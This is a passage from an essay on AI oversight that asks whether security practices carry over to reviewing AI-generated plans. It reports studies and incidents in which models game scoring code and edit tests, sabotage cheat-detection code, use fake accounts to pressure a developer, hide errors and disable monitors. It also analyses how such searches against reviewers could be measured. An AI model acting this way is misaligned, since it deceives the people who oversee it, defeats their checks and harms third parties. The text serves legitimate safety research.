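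In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI measured how often o3's written reasoning discussed scoring or oversight that was not part of the test's scenario. Such reasoning became more common as o3's abilities were trained, and later alignment training reduced it unevenly. On an impossible programming task, the share of responses containing it fell only from 62% to 58%. On a test that tempted the model to falsify safety records, it fell from 55% to 3%, and misconduct fell from 95% to under 1%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model started behaving well for good reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring and oversight. In a sample of ChatGPT's responses from ordinary use, such reasoning appeared in only about 0.03%.

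A company might hope to protect its planner by instilling good values before it trains on approval. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried something similar with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. They first trained it to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Without the constitution, the second stage raised the model's cheating rate on one set of impossible programming problems from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during the second stage didn't reduce the cheating. However, they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the second stage.

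This doesn't refute Turner, because the rule may never have become a firm value. On another set of programming problems, the models trained on the constitution cheated about as often as the original model even before anyone rewarded cheating. But a company that instilled good values in its planner and then trained it on a reviewer's approval would run the same risk wherever the reviewer could be fooled.

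## How hard current systems search against the checks on them

A planner trained to win approval benefits from fooling its reviewer, but this incentive doesn't show how hard the planner will try to do so. In 2023, Pope pointed out that ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would let it misbehave. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on scored tasks and let them work for hours with real tools, so his claim needs to be tested on newer systems.

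The evidence is easy to misread because the same bad plan can reach the reviewer in four ways. The planner may make a random error, such as misplacing a decimal point. It may exploit a flaw it happens to notice, such as by putting the risks in an appendix because the reviewer never reads appendices. It may search persistently, trying one approach after another until something gets past the reviewer. Or an employee may have asked it for plans that would fool the reviewer, in which case its success shows that it can search but not that it tends to do so unasked. Reliability engineers know how to handle random errors. Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems that at least exploit flaws, and his comparison with an attacker fits best if they also search persistently.

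### Scoring flaws met during a task

Some of the clearest cases of exploitation come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code would compare the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program found that answer in the scoring code, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that anything it submitted would match the right answer.

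How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. An early version cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. If METR is right, a planner that can accurately predict its reviewer is in much the same position as o3 was on RE-Bench.

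METR probably missed some cases of cheating. It found suspicious runs by looking for unusually high scores and by having another model flag possible cheating. When it tried both methods on one set of runs by an older model, both found the same two cases, the flagging model found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, the most likely total is about six (3 × 4 / 2), so only one case would have escaped both. But these numbers are small, and a subtle cheat that earned a believable score could easily escape both methods.

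A misunderstanding of the task can't explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. With only 20 runs per version, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, since 14 would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 50% and 85%. METR also thought o3 might have recognized the story about scientists as artificial.

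In one programming task, the agent often wrote code to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. The agent was searching for a flaw it had not already encountered, but it did so openly and in an obvious place. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the models described their tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

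Deciding what counts as cheating is often difficult. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. Since a program that follows the instructions fails such a test, the pass rate is the cheating rate.

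GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects with many files when one expected value in the tests had been made wrong, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Models cheated by editing the tests, redefining comparisons so that they always succeeded, writing programs that recognized a particular test, or writing programs that counted how often the test called them and changed their answers accordingly. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating, which looks more like a flexible search than a single habit.

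Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions. The table gives cheating rates on tasks whose tests contradicted themselves.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
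| Option to stop and call a human | Real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human | Real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test, worked very well on short problems but rather poorly on real projects. This may be why METR saw so little effect from telling o3 not to cheat on one difficult research task.

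The option to stop is more informative about motive. GPT-5 and o3 mostly stopped and reported the problem when given that option, whereas an attacker would have kept trying to get through. This suggests that the two models cheated because they had no other way to finish, not because they preferred cheating. The option changed Claude Opus 4.1's behavior much less. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. An increase is expected if failure makes models look harder for a way through, but this one is small.

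These rates come from tasks that the researchers had made impossible to complete honestly, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. The newer Claude models also cheated less than an older one, so the rates don't simply rise with ability. However, other models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems and only 42–65% on real projects, where cheating was more common. A reviewer with the same difficulty would miss cheating most often on the kind of work where the planner cheated most.

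### Failures that follow no goal

Many failures of current models aren't attempts at anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the failures are. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a program has to pass ten tests. If a model's programs always fail the same five, its error-incoherence is zero. If its programs pass each test half the time, its error-incoherence is 50%.

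The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks ranged from science questions to software repairs. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

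The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

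Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would favour reliability engineering. Averaging ten independent answers, for example, cuts the variance to a tenth, as it did in their experiments, but leaves the bias unchanged. (Averaging is seldom possible for actions in the world, because nobody can undo the first attempt before making the second.)

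This is good evidence that the models of 2025 weren't steadily pursuing hidden goals through long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that they don't exploit flaws, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful scoring errors to exploit. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. METR and ImpossibleBench studied tasks that did have scoring errors, so their results don't conflict with the hot-mess results.

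The measure also compares separate attempts, so it can't show how purposeful any single attempt was. Suppose a planner faces the same task 100 times, is honest 99 times, and once deceives the reviewer with a careful plan of fifty steps. If honesty counts as 0 and deception as 1, the average is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so 99% of the error counts as incoherence, however carefully the deception was planned. On any single yes-or-no task, the incoherent share equals the success rate, so a model that rarely fails will look incoherent for that reason alone. This effect can't explain why longer attempts were less consistent, since they were about as accurate as shorter ones, but it matters for anyone using the measure to rule out rare attacks.

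Random variation between drafts also does not protect a company whose employees forward whichever draft they expect the reviewer to like best, because it gives them a wider range to choose from.

### Effort directed at an overseer

Learning to cheat on tests may lead a model to work against the people who check it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were open to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unlike its training, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating models, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

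Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations but left much of its misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. That misbehaviour therefore seems to have come less from learning the tricks than from learning to do something forbidden. The sabotage counts as effort against an overseer, although each instance was a single act, not a long search. The experiment also made the result more likely by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks on which they worked.

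Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had already warned against reading too much into experiments of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

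Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions or criteria for what counts as scheming, or describe the results in terms of what a model wants and believes. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 lied to a worker it had hired to solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. In a chess study, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, some of which may just have been bad moves.

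Researchers often tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then order it to shut down. If the model wavers, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a useful control, in which a model gets contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. They point out that the model might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

METR's cheating study and ImpossibleBench meet these criticisms fairly well, because both counted cases and varied the instructions, and neither relied on a claim about secret goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues could compare the model's behaviour before and after it learned to cheat. The criticisms apply more strongly to studies that place a model in an elaborate story where the only useful action is a sinister one.

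A case that is harder to dismiss came a year later from AISI's own tests, in an exercise that required Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one incident in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

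This case is the closest of these to a sustained search against a reviewer, because the developer was in almost the same position as a reviewer and creating fake accounts takes more effort than exploiting a flaw the model happens to notice. However, the developer wasn't supervising the model, and AISI had asked for a break-in, though not this one. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a model asked to write a marketing campaign would do the same. It does support Coral's point that no hostility is necessary, since the model targeted a person whose approval it needed to complete its task.

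Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. If they did, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

Claude models had also broken into real systems during exercises designed by an outside company, whose software had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so a false belief may explain part of their behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the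 four known incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but the search covered only one kind of misconduct and relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Mythos 5 case and the first three of these break-ins partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This describes systems that push too hard towards a goal somebody gave them, which doesn't require a secret goal of their own.

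A model can get better at resisting its users' bad intentions while getting worse at staying within the limits of its own task, so these two kinds of safety need separate measurements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

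Evidence from use inside AI companies is less clear. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the last four as critical but took months to discover them. Six earlier cases involved unreleased models in training or testing. They included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Hiding errors is directed at an overseer, but most of the other behavior could equally come from an agent that ignores obstacles to finish its job.

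Nineteen cases don't give a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs offered a similar opportunity. The list was also incomplete. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's head, had said earlier that month that more disclosures would follow, though none as severe as those already public.

Even a full account of a case may leave the agent's aim unclear. Suppose an agent weakens the monitoring of its own work and then falsely denies it. It may have been too persistent in its task and disabled a monitor that got in the way. That explains the denial less well, although models also misreport their own actions by mistake. A control like the one with the desserts would help. The company could put an equally inconvenient program with no safety function in the agent's way and see whether the agent disables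 it as often as the monitor. If so, the agent is probably clearing obstacles, but if it disables the monitor much more often, it is probably targeting the monitoring itself.

When an agent switches off a monitor, the reviewer loses the same information whether the agent was over-persistent or had a hidden goal, so the difference matters less to the reviewer. But an over-persistent agent would then go back to its task, while an agent with a hidden goal could use the unmonitored time to pursue it.

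David Rein of METR writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from people, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Such AIs are far from the adversary Yudkowsky expects. But investigators would see the same pattern if some agents were good at hiding misconduct, since nobody would have recorded those incidents.

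### What models can do when told to

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a hacking test on a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, no deliberate route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

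The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore can't show whether either model could break into a defended company unnoticed, but it does show that current models can search a carefully built system for weaknesses its builders didn't know about. It also limits how far the hot-mess results extend. A system that reaches the same goal in 12 runs out of 12, typically after many hours of work, is pursuing that goal consistently, at least when success is easy to recognize.

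Still, AISI had told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability to do it, not their inclination. Such a test shows how much damage a system could do if it were inclined to. Conversely, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of good inclinations, since the system may have tried to misbehave and failed, or never noticed the chance.

The rate of successful deception is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose a planner tries to fool the reviewer on one plan in 10,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. One plan in a million then gets through by deception. If the planner becomes capable enough to succeed every time, the rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, without any change in its motives. A company that measured only successful deceptions would think its planner had become less honest.

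This is why the reason a risk is low matters as much as the risk itself. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Its first claim was that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.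 Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had not only the ability but also the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

A reassurance based on a model's limited ability can quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into AISI's small and weakly defended test network. By November, two models could beat the hardest network AISI had built, which its chief executive had expected to last much longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, because those were OpenAI's models and breaking into an unwatched network isn't the same as acting covertly under supervision. But anyone who relies on that claim has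 to keep testing whether it still holds.

### Measuring how hard a system searches

A company could measure its planner's search directly by planting a flaw whose rarity it knows. For instance, it could build a practice reviewer that gives top marks to any plan whose budget reads the same backwards as forwards. Suppose that one ordinary draft in 10,000 has this harmless feature. In a run of 100 drafts, chance alone would produce such a plan about 1% of the time. If the planner in fact produced one in half of its runs, it would be doing as well as about 6,900 random drafts, or 69 times better than chance. In general, if the flaw has probability p per draft and the planner finds it in a share P of its runs, its search is worth

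ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

random drafts. The company could repeat the test with longer runs, more feedback or a more capable planner to see how quickly this number grows. It would also need a control in which the odd budgets earned nothing, to check that the planner wasn't producing them for some other reason.

The company could use this number to detect a search, but not to measure how persistent it is. To measure persistence, the company could remove the flaw as soon as the planner finds it and leave another in place. A planner that keeps looking until it finds the next flaw is behaving much more like an attacker than one that took an opportunity and then returned to honest work. The company could also give the planner an honest way out, as Zhong and colleagues did, and gradually reduce the reward for taking it to see how much the planner gives up in order to cheat.

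Running the same test with instructions to find the flaw would measure the planner's ability to find it. If the planner found the flaw in 90% of runs when told to look and 2% otherwise, the company would know that its reviewer was safe mainly because the planner wasn't looking for the flaw. A change in the planner's training might suddenly remove that protection, whereas a planner that failed even when told to look would have to become more capable before it could find the flaw.

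A planner may behave differently in any of these tests if it recognizes the test. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations. Data from ordinary use would help if it included the opportunities agents didn't take as well as those they did. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra's complete runs, including the model's written reasoning. It could try to count the runs in which an agent had a chance to weaken the monitoring, and publish that count with the number of runs in which the agent took that chance.

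## Which security practices carry over to reviewing AI plans

Current models sometimes exploit flaws and sometimes make honest mistakes, so a company often can't tell which kind of planner its reviewer faces. Security practices that also catch honest mistakes are worth having either way. Others help mainly if the planner searches for the reviewer's weaknesses, and the company has to weigh the time and resources they take against the chance that it does.

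### Removing assumptions from the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Coral, the security professional in MIRI's dialogue, wants this argument to depend on as few assumptions as possible. Storing hashes instead of passwords, for example, removes the need to assume that nobody can read the password file.

The company's safety case might assume that the reviewer understands every plan, that a failed plan can do no permanent damage, and that the company carries out exactly what the reviewer approved. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If a plan includes a computer program that the planner can still edit after approval, the company may run a version the reviewer never approved. The company can remove the need for this assumption by recording a hash of the approved file and setting its computers to run only a file that matches.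 This works equally well whether the planner deliberately changes the file or an employee attaches the wrong one by mistake.

If a safety case needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. With five, it is about 77%. But a shorter list isn't always better, because two true assumptions are better than one false one, as Coral points out. She also warns against replacing one solid defence with many weak ones. If an amateur encrypted a message with twenty homemade codes in a row, an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

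The company can't remove every assumption this way. Someone has to judge whether a plan is good, and that judgement may be wrong. But the company can limit how much depends on that judgement by restricting what an approved plan can affect.

### Testing with a search that adapts

Security testers try an attack and use the result to choose the next one. A team would test the reviewer the same way, by submitting harmful plans and revising the ones that came closest to approval. A second AI could do this much faster.

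If the reviewer rejects every plan in a fixed sample of 3,000 typical bad plans, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 plans of that kind. This estimate doesn't cover plans that somebody has selected or revised to get past the reviewer. The Go program KataGo had played an enormous number of ordinary games before programs trained to beat it found its weaknesses.

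Suppose the reviewer confuses kilowatts with megawatts, which matters in one ordinary plan in 500, and approves any plan that cites a certain retired engineer, which one ordinary plan in a billion does. A sample of 3,000 ordinary plans will almost certainly include cases of the first flaw but not the second. An adaptive search may find the second flaw first if citing experts raises a plan's rating a little and citing engineers raises it more. If the planner is merely fallible, the company should fix the confusion over units and could probably ignore the second flaw. A planner trained on approval might find the second flaw too, so the company would need to fix both. Adaptive testing can therefore find flaws that a sample misses, but it can't replace the sample because it doesn't show how often each flaw matters in ordinary work.

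If the testers find no harmful plan that the reviewer approves, the planner may still find one because it is better at searching. Google DeepMind faces a similar problem when it tests protections against people who misuse its models, since a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. Its solution, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is to give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a lower bar for success. For instance, if the reviewer approves plans rated 8 or higher, the company could count it as a failure when a harmful plan gets a 6. To choose that margin, the company would still have to guess how much better the planner is than the testers.

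### Outside experts who try to break the design

Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented what he thought was a brilliant cipher when he was a student in the early 1970s. Years later, he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. Arbital attributes such mistakes to inventors failing to imagine the attacker properly. They picture someone who looks at a page of scrambled symbols and gives up. Cryptographers therefore distrust a new cipher until other experts have spent years trying to break it.

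The company could likewise give outsiders its review procedure and ask them to get a harmful plan approved. Pope complained that alignment researchers seldom agree on whether anything has broken, but the result of this test would be clear because the outsiders would know their plan was harmful. However, the test covers only harms the outsiders can think of, and a much more capable planner might produce others.

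Outside review also helps when the planner is fallible, because a designer who overlooks a possible attack may overlook a possible accident for the same reason. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping testers separate from the people who build the protections, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. But someone who knows how to break a system may not know how to fix it. One of Felten's readers on the CITP blog remarked that hackers generally have strikingly little insight into designing secure systems.

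Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design because its security rests on a secret key that users can change, but a human reviewer has no such key. A public list of tricks that fool reviewers might also end up in the next planner's training text. The company would do better to show outsiders everything privately and publish the weaknesses only after fixing them, if at all.

### Odd but harmless behaviour

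Felten disliked harmless failures because a clever adversary can combine them. Another of his readers described a computer that reports a missing file faster than it refuses access to an existing one. Most programmers would ignore the difference, but a stranger could use it to find out which confidential files exist.

Arbital points out that an oddity in AI may also be a sign of a deeper error that a stronger optimizer will expose. Suppose a reviewer's rating of a plan rises from 7 to 8 when the planner adds an irrelevant paragraph about the weather. The paragraph is harmless, but the reviewer is evidently responding to something other than the plan's merits, and the planner may find more ways to raise the rating without improving the plan.

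Investigating every oddity carries over less easily than the other practices. A programmer can usually trace a crash to a line of code, but nobody can reliably trace a strange sentence to its cause inside a neural network. Language models also produce a lot of strange sentences. If the planner writes 1,000 plans a week, 50 of them contain something odd, and each oddity takes two hours to investigate, the company needs more than two full-time employees for this work. It would be more practical to investigate oddities that recur or that change the reviewer's verdict. Recurring ones are worth investigating even if the planner is fallible rather than hostile, because they suggest a systematic error, whereas a single odd sentence is probably noise.

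### A true proof and a leaked password

Security engineers want mathematical proofs because a proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only a sample. But even correct proofs don't guarantee security. In Arbital's story, the builder of the password program proved that it never performs the dangerous action without the password, and that it never replies with anything except "Yep" or "Nope". He even inspected the chip's transistors under a microscope to make sure that the hardware matched the proof. The delay before each "Nope" still reveals the password, one letter at a time.

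Suppose each correct letter delays the reply by one microsecond, while network delays vary at random by about 100 microseconds. A single reply is useless to an attacker, but averaging a million replies reduces the random variation to 0.1 microseconds, enough to reveal the extra microsecond. Repeating each of the 520 necessary guesses a million times takes about six days at 1,000 attempts a second. If the program accepted only one attempt a second, the attack would take more than 16 years. The builder had left out this standard limit on attempts, presumably because he thought his proof made it unnecessary.

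The missing property is easy to write down. Let O(g, p) be everything an outsider can observe after typing the guess g when the real password is p. The program is safe from this kind of leak if, for every guess g and any two passwords p and q that are both different from g,

O(g, p) = O(g, q).

The equation means that a wrong guess must look the same from outside whatever the real password is. The builder proved this for the words of the reply but not for their timing. He could fix that leak by making every wrong guess take the same time to reject. But O also includes the computer's power consumption and the radio waves it gives off, and Arbital mentions that the way a program uses memory can make a computer transmit on mobile phone frequencies. A mathematician can prove the equation for any list of observations but can't prove that the list is complete, because that depends on the physical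 world.

A company could make the same mistake with its planner. It might prove that the planner can send the reviewer only a completed standard form. That restriction would block some attacks on the reviewer's computer, but the planner could still mislead the reviewer with what it wrote on the form.

### Claude's proofs about software

Until recently, proving even simple properties of ordinary software took too much expert work to be practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

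The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

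The leaky password program could pass this kind of check because it never crashes. Many logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, could pass it for the same reason. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Other proofs cover more ambitious properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to examine and trust, or one line for every 250 lines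 of proof.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that people don't have to trust an AI that writes a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. This makes proof unusually attractive against a planner that may be looking for flaws, since a persuasive argument can fool a human reviewer but not a proof checker. Checkers can have bugs too, and Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new proofs now consider the possibility that an AI has exploited such a bug.

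A more likely problem is that the AI proves the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a firm that does such verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that an AI rewarded for finishing a proof may weaken the statement until it can prove it. In their example from a benchmark, an AI had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

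In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI translated graduate-level mathematics into statements for a checker. The checker could read 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original, so about a third of the readable ones were wrong. In another case, Claude had to describe how the program Etcd keeps several computers in agreement. It essentially reproduced the description from a well-known research paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Claude's library proofs reduce this risk because their statements came from existing tests, so people had already decided what should count as a failure.

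### Proofs about plans

A program is precisely defined, and the rules of the machine determine what it does. The results of a plan depend partly on weather, worn equipment and what people decide to do. To prove that a plan is safe, someone would have to describe all of that mathematically and define "safe" as well. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), any such proof depends on a stated property, a model, assumptions, and a match between the model and the real system. Engineers can check that match fairly well for a program on a known chip. But if the model of a power grid is poor, even a perfect proof about a plan to change the grid may be less useful than an hour spent consulting an experienced operator.

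Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which property was verified. He also thinks that correctness becomes harder to define exactly as software gets closer to its users. A database has fairly clear rules, but there is no formula for a comfortable car seat. Like comfort, most of what the reviewer cares about in a marketing campaign is hard to define exactly.

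*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found the same weakness in translation that Tolmach and Klaus describe. It warns that proofs built on these translations may give false assurance. It also discusses an experiment in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. For example, a plan might shut down a grid's old control system and then start a new one. If a safety check blocks only the second step, the grid is left without a control system.

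Proof is most useful to the company for guaranteeing limits on what a plan can do. Engineers might prove that the software in an approved plan can change only certain settings, by certain amounts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for AI infrastructure, where proof can remove whole classes of flaws but not every risk. Proven limits hold whether the planner blunders or schemes, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the permitted changes are wise.

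### Two reviews of one change to a power grid

Suppose the planner proposes new software for a grid with 200 power lines. A line can safely carry more electricity when it is cool, so the software would adjust each line's limit to its temperature, which would save a lot of money. Each line has two temperature sensors, and the software uses the higher reading.

A reliability-style review starts with faults that are likely to occur. The engineers replay several years of weather and demand, switch off sensors at random, and discover that a broken sensor reports zero degrees, which the software treats as a very cold day. The second sensor protects against this. If each sensor reads far too low for one hour in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both do so for one hour in 100 million. The grid has about 1.75 million line-hours a year, so a double failure would happen somewhere on it about once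 every 57 years. The engineers also find that the maintenance records are out of date, and that the software would overload a line that needs repairs. They ask for better records and a trial on five lines, then recommend approval.

In a security-style review, the reviewer asks what would happen if somebody chose the sensor readings, and finds that all 400 sensors use the same network and password. Anyone with that password can make every line look cold on the hottest afternoon of the year, so the figure of once in 57 years does not apply to an attack.

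The security reviewers also ask how the planner chose this plan. It had compared 10,000 drafts in a simulator and submitted the one with the largest savings. Suppose the simulator contains an error that lets the transformers at the ends of the lines carry any load, and that one draft in 5,000 benefits from it. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 drafts does so is about 86%, and if the error adds more to the simulated savings than the real differences between drafts, the planner will submit such a draft. Replaying old weather in the same simulator won't reveal the problem. The reviewers therefore test the plan in a second simulator, built by other people and never used by the planner, and this test is useful even if they have no reason to suspect the planner.

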